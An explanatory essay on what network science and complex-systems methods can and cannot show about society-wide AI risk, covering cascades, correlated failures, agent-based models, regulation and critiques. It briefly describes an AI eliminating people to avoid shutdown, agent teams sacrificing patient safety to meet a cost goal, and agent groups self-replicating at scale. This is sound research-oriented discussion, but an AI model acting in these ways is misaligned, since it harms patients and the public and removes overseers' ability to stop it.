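# What network science and complex systems methods reveal about society-wide AI risk

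## What these models are, and what it means for one to predict

Network science is the study of things and the links between them, such as people who talk, banks that lend to each other, and computers that exchange data. Complex systems research is the broader study of systems, such as markets and epidemics, whose behaviour depends on how their many parts interact. Some researchers in both fields argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm whole societies through failures that affect many users at once, false information that spreads widely, and opinions that become more alike.

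Society-wide risk here means harm that appears across a population and can't be detected by examining a single system. A laboratory can test a chatbot on medical questions and learn how often it errs. But researchers can't tell from that test whether a thousand clinics will get the same wrong answer in the same week, because that depends on how many clinics use the chatbot and what else they have in common. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, which are hard to understand by analyzing their components one at a time. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) similarly treats the breakdown of a financial system as emerging from interactions between its participants, who in turn react to the market they create.

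A network is a set of nodes and the links between them, and a node's degree is its number of links. A cascade is the chain of changes that follows when a change in one node triggers changes in others.

### Contagion and common cause

Harm can reach many nodes in two ways. In contagion, a state such as an illness, a default or a belief passes from node to node along the links. With a common cause, a shared fault or input makes many nodes fail at once without anything passing between them.

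Sharing a tool makes it more likely that all its users fail at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance that their diagnostic tool is faulty. The expected number of hospitals with a fault is one, whether they all use the same tool or each use a different one. If the tools are different and their faults are independent, the chance that all 100 fail together is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. If the hospitals share a tool, that chance is 1%. Sharing also makes it more likely that no hospital has a fault, with a 99% chance compared with about 37% for independent tools. An inspector who visits only one hospital would find the same 1% risk in either case.

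Both routes have disrupted hospitals. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed the Windows computers that installed it. No computer infected another. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from the public internet and detected disruption at 759 (34.0%) of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. These scans infer a disruption when a system doesn't respond, so some of those hospitals may have had an unrelated fault. But unrelated faults can't account for much of the disruption, because one of the two kinds of scan detected about six outages a day in the preceding two weeks and 128 on the day of the update.

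The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was an example of contagion. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer and demands payment, and it spread from machine to machine over the internet. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England (34%). Only 34 of those trusts had devices locked by the ransomware. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, in some cases because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The infections also had a common cause, since every infected organisation was running a Windows system that was unpatched or out of support.

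So the routes can mix, and you can't tell them apart from a count of affected hospitals, but they need different remedies. A researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more devices by activating a kill switch, and better-managed firewalls would have kept it out. Cutting the hospitals off from one another would not have stopped the CrowdStrike update, because each hospital received it from the same supplier. Caccioli and colleagues describe the same two dangers for banks. A bank can fail because a borrower defaults on its loan, or because the bank holds the same asset as everyone else when the price drops. Losses from the price drop can then cause defaults, or forced selling that pushes the price down further.

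### The reproduction number

The basic measure of contagion, the reproduction number R, comes from the study of disease. It is the average number of further cases that one case causes. An outbreak can keep growing if R is above one, but always dies out eventually if R is below one. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the average size of an outbreak with R below one as 1/(1 − R).

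To derive the formula, let S be the expected size of a cascade, including the first case. That case causes R further cases on average, and each of those starts a cascade that also has expected size S. So S = 1 + R × S, which gives S = 1/(1 − R). *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) also treats a cascade as one message plus the cascades it sets off, and finds that the sizes it predicts agree well with those on Twitter.

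The formula is awkward to use in practice when R is near one, because small changes in R then produce large changes in the average cascade size. An R of 0.90 gives an average of 10 cases, 0.95 gives 20, and 0.99 gives 100. A team that measured R as 0.95, give or take 0.04, would have done careful work by most standards, but it would know only that the average cascade is between 11 and 100 cases.

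Outbreak sizes are also skewed. When R is 0.9, the most common outbreak is a single case that infects nobody, but a few long chains raise the mean to ten cases. Chance also matters when R is above one. In the simplest version of the theory, as Arinaminpathy and McLean note, an outbreak that begins with one case still dies out with probability 1/R, so a disease with an R of 2 dies out after half of its introductions.

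### Thresholds

All this assumes that each contact has its own separate chance of passing something on, which is roughly true of germs. But people deciding whether to join a protest or sell a share often look at what several others have done. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) presents a model of such cases. Every node starts switched off, and the modeller switches on a small seed, perhaps a single node. The other nodes then update in random order. Each switches on if the fraction of its neighbours that are on has reached its threshold, and then stays on.

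In a large, sparse network with a tiny seed, almost no node has two active neighbours at the start. The cascade can therefore start only through nodes that a single active neighbour can activate. For a node with k neighbours, one active neighbour is a fraction 1/k of the total, which is enough if 1/k is at least as large as the node's threshold. Watts calls such nodes "vulnerable". With a threshold of 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one in five is 20%, but a node with six is not, because one in six is just under 17%.

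A cascade can go global, meaning that it takes over a sizeable fraction of even an enormous network, only if the vulnerable nodes are numerous enough and linked closely enough to form a cluster that runs right through it. In symbols the condition is

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where the sum runs over every possible degree k, pₖ is the share of nodes with k links, ρₖ is the probability that a node with k links is vulnerable, and z is the average degree. It looks less arbitrary after dividing both sides by z. A link followed at random leads to a node of degree k with probability k pₖ/z, since well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links. That node switches on with probability ρₖ, and it then has k − 1 other links along which to pass the change. The sum is a reproduction number for the opening phase of the cascade, and the condition requires it to exceed one.

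Suppose everyone has exactly five contacts and a threshold of 0.18. The left side is 5 × 4 = 20, well above the average degree of 5, and each early adopter sets off four more. If everyone has a sixth contact, nobody is vulnerable and the left side drops to zero. Extra contacts, by contrast, only make a disease spread more easily. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that, in networks where degrees vary little, a disease spreads widely if its transmission rate is above one divided by the average degree, while a threshold cascade can do so if the threshold is below that same number. Using a disease model for a belief, or the reverse, may therefore wrongly predict whether extra contacts help or hinder its spread.

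On random networks, where degrees vary, the change is less abrupt. Global cascades occur within a range of connectivity, which at a threshold of 0.18 runs from an average of about one contact to about six. Near the upper end of that range, most nodes have too many neighbours for one of them to tip the node, so nearly every shock dies at once, but a connected cluster of vulnerable nodes still exists. In one set of 1,000 trials there, Watts saw a single global cascade, which reached almost the whole network and started from a shock indistinguishable from the other 999.

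In this model, wider differences in threshold among nodes make global cascades more likely, while wider differences in degree make them less likely, at least after a random shock. The mathematics therefore does not support the general claim that more diversity is safer.

Watts's condition is a mean-field approximation, which calculates the collective result from average conditions without simulating each actor. Caccioli and colleagues report that, compared with simulations, it marks the boundary of the danger zone only roughly, and that a longer version is more accurate. They also show that the model needs few changes to become one of bank failure. The nodes become banks, the links become loans, and a bank's threshold becomes its capital divided by its total lending to other banks. A bank that has spread that lending evenly fails once the fraction of its borrowers in default exceeds that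 ratio. Determining whether actual banks fail this way would require empirical evidence beyond this equivalence. Watts acknowledged in 2002 that data on the sizes of real cascades were lacking, so it was unclear which systems, if any, the model described.

### How many independent decision-makers?

Common causes need a different measure. Suppose N people each make an error-prone judgement and somebody takes the average. If the errors are independent, the variance of that average, meaning how much it swings from one occasion to the next, shrinks in proportion to N. If the errors of any two people have an average correlation of r, it shrinks less. The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of truly independent people whose average would swing by the same amount:

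effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

This equals N when r is zero and 1 when r is one. For values of r in between, it rises towards 1/r as N grows, so a million decision-makers correlated at 0.5 count as about two. Weak correlation also lowers the count considerably, and 100 people correlated at 0.1 count as about nine.

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and they have had to account for it since the 1960s because people from the same household or village tend to answer alike. Language models also tend to answer alike. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on which software packages have to do with cryptography. Their vote totals varied about three times as much as independent votes would have, which makes the five models equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. Begin, Gho and colleagues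 (2026) tested whether the ceiling is real in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had copies of one small model trade in a simulated betting market on the answers to factual questions, and measured a correlation of 0.70 between the copies' errors, so that ten copies counted as about 1.4 forecasters. As the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, that figure stayed nearly flat, between 1.41 and 1.48, as the formula predicts. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

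*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to monoculture, the condition in which many decision-makers rely on the same or nearly the same model, data or supplier. It considers investors who take advice from AI agents in a market where one provider has about 80% of chatbot use. However many clients there are, their views vary like those of about 2.0 independent investors. Splitting the clients evenly among a great many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because Kohli assumes, based on earlier measurements, that 48% of the variation in views is common to all the companies' models.

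It is easy to read too much into these figures. They describe only what r measures, so a high correlation between investors' opinions doesn't mean they will all sell on the same day. They also don't distinguish contagion from a shared fault, since both produce correlation. And an average correlation is a poor guide to the worst case. If two suppliers each serve 50 of the 100 hospitals in the earlier example, and their faults are independent, the average correlation between hospitals is about 0.5. The chance that all 100 fail together is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each year whether all the hospitals run one shared version of the tool or each runs its own. The average correlation is again 0.5, and the effective number is again about two, but the chance that all 100 fail together is one in 200, fifty times higher.

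### What an agent-based model is

Formulas like these need strong simplifying assumptions. An agent-based model relaxes some of them by simulating many individual actors who follow stated rules, and the researcher observes the collective result. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from around 1970. Rifaki (2026) ran it at unusually large scale in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*.

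1. The program lays out a square grid, fills 90% of the cells at random, and makes half of the agents type A and half type B.
2. For each agent it works out what share of the neighbours in the eight surrounding cells are of the agent's own type. The agent is content if that share is at least T, a number that is the same for everyone.
3. It lists the discontented agents, shuffles the list, and moves them one at a time to randomly chosen empty cells. Each move changes the neighbourhoods that later movers face.
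4. It repeats the second and third steps until nobody moves, the level of segregation settles, or 2,000 rounds have passed.
5. Rifaki then repeats the whole run 50 times for each of 50 values of T and five sizes of grid, which comes to 12,500 runs.

The grid goes from mixed to segregated over a narrow range of T, around 0.275. When T is 0.3, the grid segregates even though agents can be satisfied as a minority among their neighbors and none of them prefers segregation.

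Rifaki also used the model to test the cascade formula. When one agent leaves, its neighbours of the same type have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and some may now want to leave too. Counting the possible neighbourhoods gives a value for R, for instance 0.37 when T is 0.30. Rifaki took grids that had settled, moved one contented agent, and followed the resulting cascade, 2,000 times for each value of T. The median cascade was a single move at every T. For T up to 0.325, the average cascade came within about 15% of 1/(1 − R). From 0.375 upwards, where R was above about 0.6, the formula gave roughly double the true average, apparently because branches of the cascade ran into each other and the formula still counted them as separate. This error arose in close to ideal conditions, with exactly known rules and no measurement error.

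Other agent-based models use different rules. In some, agents shift their opinions towards the average of their neighbours' opinions. In a generative simulation, language models simulate the people. The method is attractive because modellers can choose the rules, but this is also a weakness, because a modeller with enough rules can produce almost any collective result.

### Explaining, projecting, forecasting

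A model can serve at least three purposes, and much of the disagreement over these methods comes from using a model built for one purpose to serve another.

A model can explain how something could happen. Schelling's grid shows that mild preferences are enough to produce stark segregation, but it doesn't show that any actual city became segregated for that reason, or predict which cities will. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) defends this kind of work by separating explanation from prediction, and lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. Plate tectonics gives the distinction some support, since it explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict the day of the next one. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a rejoinder in the same journal, objects that scientists have judged explanations by their predictions for centuries and that agent-based modellers don't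 need an exemption. The rejoinder has a point, because an explanation that implies nothing observable is hard to distinguish from a story. Even plate tectonics predicts where most earthquakes will occur and how fast continents drift.

A model can also project, which means working out what would follow if certain assumptions held. Kohli calculates that AI advisers in charge of 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 stock market crash by about 8.6 percentage points. No such advisers held 10% of the market in 2020, so the figure can't be checked against what happened. *How Computational Models Predict* (2012) lists this problem among critics' standing complaints. They say conditional predictions can't be tested, because a modeller can always reply that the conditions were not met. They also say that the models have a poor record of prediction, that they reflect their builders' beliefs,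 and that prediction was never their main purpose.

A forecast is an unconditional statement about what will happen, with a date and a quantity or a probability, and it can turn out wrong.

A forecast has skill only to the extent that it improves on a baseline, which is a simple prediction such as "next month will be like this month". Without that comparison, a forecast of a rare event can look very good even if it has no skill. If a disaster strikes in one year out of 100, a person who predicts "no disaster" every year is right 99% of the time but does no better than the baseline.

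The next test is out-of-sample, meaning it uses data that played no part in building or tuning the model. This matters because a model with enough adjustable parts will fit the past whether or not it has captured anything real. Kohli runs such a test on an index meant to warn of mass selling. The usual score for such an index is R² (unrelated to the reproduction number), where 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. On cases held back for the test, the index scored 0.56, clearly beating two natural alternatives, a measure of how concentrated the AI providers are (−0.01) and a measure of how far their views agree (0.12). But the held-back cases were simulated economies from Kohli's own model, so the test shows that the index can predict what happens in that model, and real markets may behave differently.

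Probability forecasts can also be judged by their calibration. When a forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should happen. (Modellers also use "calibration" to mean setting a model's parameters to match data, which is not evidence of skill.) Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and society-wide disasters are rare. If the true risk of some AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of fifty years without one is about 61%. If the true risk is 2% a year, the chance is still about 36%, so fifty years without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish between the two.

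These difficulties have led to three views of what the methods can do. On the systems view, the danger lies in connections that tests of single systems miss, and only models of those connections can reveal it. On the sceptical view, the models explain events after the fact but rarely predict them. On the measurement-first view, the models do predict events when somebody can measure how the parts behave. For example, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) gave a language model the same decision hundreds of times before working out what a network of such agents would do.

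## The case that society-wide AI risk lies in the connections

The holders of the systems view include lawyers, philosophers and mathematicians. They share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole.
2. Feedback loops and shared infrastructure let small harms compound into large ones.
3. Tests of one model at a time can't detect either problem.
4. Risk assessment and law must therefore cover the whole population of AI systems, along with the people and institutions that depend on them.

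AI agents are models that act with little supervision, for example by running code or sending messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that agents that pass their individual tests can still fail together. Such failures often take many rounds of interaction to develop, so question-and-answer tests generally miss them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point about bank supervision, where one faulty agent is a problem for the bank that uses it, but many agents built on the same model are a problem for financial stability.

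*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives several examples of feedback that support the second premise. Algorithms that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into the next round of predictions. AI-written text ends up in the training data of later models, so errors could grow from one generation to the next. Cascades can also cross from one network to another, as when a power cut takes down internet services and the loss of those services causes further power cuts.

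Connections also bring benefits, which can hide the danger. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall at once. Anyone who judged safety by counting small accidents would think the ladders had become safer.

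### Gradual erosion and sudden takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this reasoning to the worst outcomes, human extinction and a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a single superintelligent system abruptly causes the catastrophe. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates people so that they can't switch it off.

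Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many lesser harms from AI wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. No single system has to be powerful enough to cause that collapse alone. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-made fakes, surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

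If this is right, the common division between researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry about discrimination or misinformation makes little sense, because discrimination and misinformation could lead to the catastrophe the first group fears. The two pathways also call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of agencies that each monitor one sector and share what they find.

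One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic didn't cause a collapse, so it is also evidence of resilience. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the hypothesis at least directs monitoring towards critical thresholds and early warning signals. This answer assumes that such signals appear in time and that people can recognise them.

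The hypothesis also requires harms to arrive faster than societies repair them. Suppose AI-related disruptions remove five points of resilience a year, on a 100-point scale, and institutions restore a fixed share of the accumulated loss each year. The loss levels off at 50 points if they restore a tenth and at 25 if they restore a fifth. A society that collapses after losing 30 points would collapse in the ninth year at the lower repair rate and never at the higher one. Kasirzadeh adds that the damage weakens the capacity for repair, but doesn't estimate how fast harm or repair happens and says that models of these feedbacks still need to be built and validated. The scenario's figures, such as the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, are part of the story and not forecasts.

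### What the view asks of regulators

Kolt and colleagues worry that by the time officials understand what an AI system does to society, it may be too late to intervene. They therefore want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, institutions to keep revising their rules as information comes in, and the threshold for action to allow for incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards based on the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, without waiting for the final report.

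Kolt and colleagues argue for acting quickly because the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early action only adds up. If a harm doubles every month, ten cases become 640 in six months, whereas six months of a precaution are about six times as burdensome as one. This argument is persuasive for harms that do spread exponentially. Kolt and colleagues accept that condition and tell regulators to consider how interconnected a system is before they act. But that requires some estimate of whether the harm will grow or die out, and when the reproduction number is near one, even a careful measurement may not show which will happen.

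Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) apply the idea to law in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They trace it to finance, where a standard definition of systemic risk is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They draw four criteria from finance and other fields: the harm is large in scale, it can exceed the sum of individual losses, it may be irreversible, and it spreads in ways that are hard to predict. Such harm can come from one model that everybody uses, from several models that fail together, or from models built into large platforms or public institutions.

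The European Union's AI Act uses the same term but attaches it to individual models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act equates with those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. (Kolt and colleagues complain that the definition largely ignores cascades, but they quote it without the clause on spreading.)

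Hacker and colleagues think the EU AI Act's focus on advanced models is a mistake. The rules cover a large model that few people use but may miss a small one built into critical infrastructure. A model can also stop being classed as a systemic risk when competitors overtake it, even though its risks haven't changed. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would drop the AI Act's references to the most advanced models and to market impact.

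The narrow definition also shapes what people measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public index of systemic risk, built by running tests from 19 benchmarks on 18 models. The tests cover the categories in the EU's code of practice, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Readers can use scores like these to compare models, but not to find out how many hospitals or banks rely on the same one.

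The broad definition has its own weakness, which is that it is hard to tell where the boundary lies. Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to large-scale discrimination, false statements by chatbots and environmental damage, and find all three systemic. They exclude isolated errors, such as a wrong birthday, but give no numerical threshold for any of the criteria.

### Two experiments on groups of agents

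The first premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can put agents together and observe them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders couldn't message each other.

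One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught, and it showed which goal the agents favored.

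Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. These gaps didn't predict the gaps on the second job, a news recommender whose safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

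Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which is not statistically significant. The labels may be biased towards this explanation because the labelling model saw each run's final result first, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

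Changing how the team was organized gives more direct evidence. When one coder was responsible for the whole program's safety and the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, the sepsis score was 32 points higher than the basic team's. Peer review and a group chat didn't reliably help.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, one agent acting for everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

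| Setting | Coordinator | Team | A remedy and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead who ranks jobs by value: better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last item: 97% |
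| Patients seek urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% success | 71% | Stricter booking instructions: 95% |
| Assistants arrange group meals and trips | Honours a key request about twice as often as the team | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages: 73% of failed runs succeed, against 46% when simply repeated |

In the budget setting, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group-booking setting, the key request was almost always on its way to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

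These results complicate the idea that the danger lies in connections, because an extra connection can help or harm depending on the task. Without a message channel, the Opus 5 teams in the budget setting fell from 30% to 7% of the best possible value. In the clinic setting, where agents could also read shared notes, teams without messages did as well or better with four of the five models, and Opus 5 teams did about 11 points better.

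Most of the failures also involved neither contagion nor a common cause. Often a job went undone because no agent took charge of it, which a contagion model of the team would not have predicted. Similarity among agents can also make a group perform worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using two of the four models allocated resources better when each agent's prompt contained a unique number than when all the prompts contained the same number.

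### From the premises to the conclusion

The two experiments establish the first premise, which needs only a clear counterexample. They don't show how common or severe such failures are across a society. The largest team had 52 agents, and changing the rules or roles often removed most of the problem. When strangers' agents meet on the open internet, there may be nobody to set those rules, as Paliskara and colleagues point out.

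The second premise is better supported for shared infrastructure than for feedback. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt hundreds of hospitals, and there is separate evidence on how far AI systems share errors. The claim that AI harms will feed on one another across society relies mainly on imagined cases and on analogies with power grids, pandemics and banks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), for example, works through scenarios in which AI agents trade electricity or help run social welfare. Such scenarios are a reasonable way to find out what to look for, but they can't show how often these harms will happen.

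The calculation for the 100 hospitals already supports the third premise where a tool is shared. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) extends this with a mathematical model in which collaboration makes agents more capable, so a group too small to copy itself in a laboratory test might be able to do so at a larger size. This result depends on collaboration helping. In the shared-budget setting of *Worse Together*, larger teams did worse, though agents with a common goal might behave differently.

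Someone can accept all three premises and still doubt that models of the whole are reliable, because the failure of one method is not evidence that another works. A third option is to run the agents together in a controlled setting, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends and both experiments did. This works for a team or a company's systems, but nobody can reproduce a whole society in a laboratory.

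Leading proponents of this view don't claim to be able to forecast. They argue for precaution under ignorance, which doesn't require predicting any particular cascade. Kolt and colleagues write that neither engineers nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that for global catastrophes we know neither the full set of possible outcomes nor their likelihoods.

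Uncertainty about how one failure leads to another is also a reason to distrust any precise probability that AI will set off a chain of failures across society. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the most anyone can say is that each has a 30% to 70% chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole chain is then between 0.2% and 17%. A forecaster who picks 50% for every step will get 3%, a figure that looks more precise than the estimates behind it.

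## The case that these models explain after the fact and rarely predict

Precaution doesn't depend on forecasts, so a poor forecasting record wouldn't refute the systems view. But people who hold that view still need to know what passes from person to person, what shape the networks have, and whether a society is near a tipping point, where a small further change would produce a large shift in the whole system. Sceptics doubt that researchers can establish even these things with the models. Most of their evidence comes from public health, ecology and climate science, where researchers have had longer to check such claims than they have in the study of AI.

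### Influence or likeness

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported in 2007 that obesity seemed to spread between people who were close. They had reconstructed a social network from Framingham Heart Study records, which the article *Common sense* describes as covering more than 12,000 people over 32 years. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* reports that people were significantly more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse became obese in a given period.

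Friends can become similar without influencing each other, though. They may share a common cause, such as a fast-food restaurant that opened near both of them. Or they may have become friends because of something that also affects weight. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose injuries then change their weight. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form links homophily.

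Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observation alone can't, in general, separate influence from homophily on an unrecorded trait. Suppose that a taste for thrills affects both whom people befriend and what they do, and that Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's behaviour last year is a clue to his taste for thrills and, because friends tend to share that taste, to Ian's as well. Ian's taste affects what he does this year, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey doesn't influence Ian. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because that behaviour reveals his taste only imperfectly.

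Christakis and Fowler addressed this worry by looking at friendships that only one person names. A shared cause such as a new restaurant should affect both people equally, so if the namer follows the named friend more than the reverse, influence looks like the explanation. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people whose behaviour depended only on their own hidden trait and chance, not on their friends. People tended to befriend those with a similar trait, and each named one friend, with some preference for acquaintances whose trait was near the middle of the range. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimates still leaned in the direction that influence would produce.

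Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher had made the same point with less mathematics in 2008. They applied standard methods for detecting contagion to acne, headaches and height among teenagers, and all three seemed to spread between friends. Nobody catches height. The apparent effects shrank and lost statistical significance after they adjusted for shared surroundings. (A later survey of the causes of acne, *A Review of Advancement on Influencing Factors of Acne*, nevertheless lists the acne result among social factors.)

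The error can be large even when the data are good. Sinan Aral and colleagues (2009) studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. They compared people who had a friend on the service with people who didn't but who resembled them on 46 recorded characteristics. They attributed at least half of the adoptions to homophily, so crediting all of them to influence would have overstated it at least twofold. The remainder is only an upper limit on influence, because matching can't adjust for traits outside the 46. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020) matched people on preferences inferred from their earlier choices, which reduced the estimate of influence more than matching on other observable characteristics did.

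The same ambiguity affects claims about AI. If people who use the same chatbot hold similar opinions, the chatbot may have changed their minds, or people who were already similar may have chosen it. Altering the chatbot would change their opinions only in the first case. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* makes a similar point about hospitals that transfer patients to one another. If the hospitals became partners because they already worked alike, adding links is unlikely to spread good practice.

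Experiments can separate influence from homophily because the researcher decides who is exposed to what. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest calculating how much resemblance homophily alone could produce and treating any excess as evidence of influence. Their argument weakens explanations more than forecasts. Joey's past behaviour helps predict Ian's whatever the reason, as long as nobody intervenes, but a regulator who wants to change the outcome needs to know the cause.

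### Scale-free networks

Critics also question patterns that researchers claim to find everywhere. The best known is the scale-free network, in which the fraction of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−α) for some fixed α. If α is 2, nodes with 10 links are four times as common as nodes with 20, and nodes with 1,000 links are four times as common as nodes with 2,000. The ratio is the same at every scale, hence the name. Such a network has many nodes with few links and a few hubs with an enormous number. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed in 1999 that very different networks share this pattern because new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links.

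The exponent matters because of a result about epidemics. In a mean-field approximation, a disease can spread widely if its transmission rate exceeds

⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

which is the average degree divided by the average squared degree. If every node has the same degree k, this is k/k², or 1/k, the rule that applies where degrees vary little. In a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the hubs make the average squared degree grow without limit as the network grows. The threshold then falls towards zero, and even a barely transmissible disease can spread. If the networks that carry AI-written falsehoods were like this, making each falsehood somewhat less catching might not prevent large outbreaks.

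Stumpf and Porter argued in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012) that most reported power laws lacked statistical support. In a passage that Cottenie quotes, they wrote that even the statistically successful ones offered "little more than anecdotal value". Broido and Clauset ran a much larger check, on 928 data sets, in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019). For each network, they found the range of high degrees that best fitted a power law, tested whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four other curves over the same range. This procedure favours the power law, because it compares all the curves on the range where the power law fits best.

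Only 4% of the data sets met the strictest standard for scale-free structure. It required nearly all the simple networks derived from a data set to have a plausible power law covering at least 50 nodes, an exponent between 2 and 3, and no better-fitting alternative. When only about half of those networks had to meet these conditions, 10% of the data sets qualified. Nearly half (49%) showed no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure. A log-normal curve, which also allows for large hubs, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. Social networks, the kind that matters most for the spread of beliefs, were at best weakly scale-free.

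Defenders think this standard is too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compare it to expecting Newton's laws to hold perfectly in a world with friction. They require only that the tail of the distribution approach a power law at very high degrees. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 networks qualified. But they count exponents up to 5, a limit they call arbitrary. The epidemic threshold vanishes only when the exponent is below 3, so a network can qualify as scale-free without having the property that made such networks interesting.

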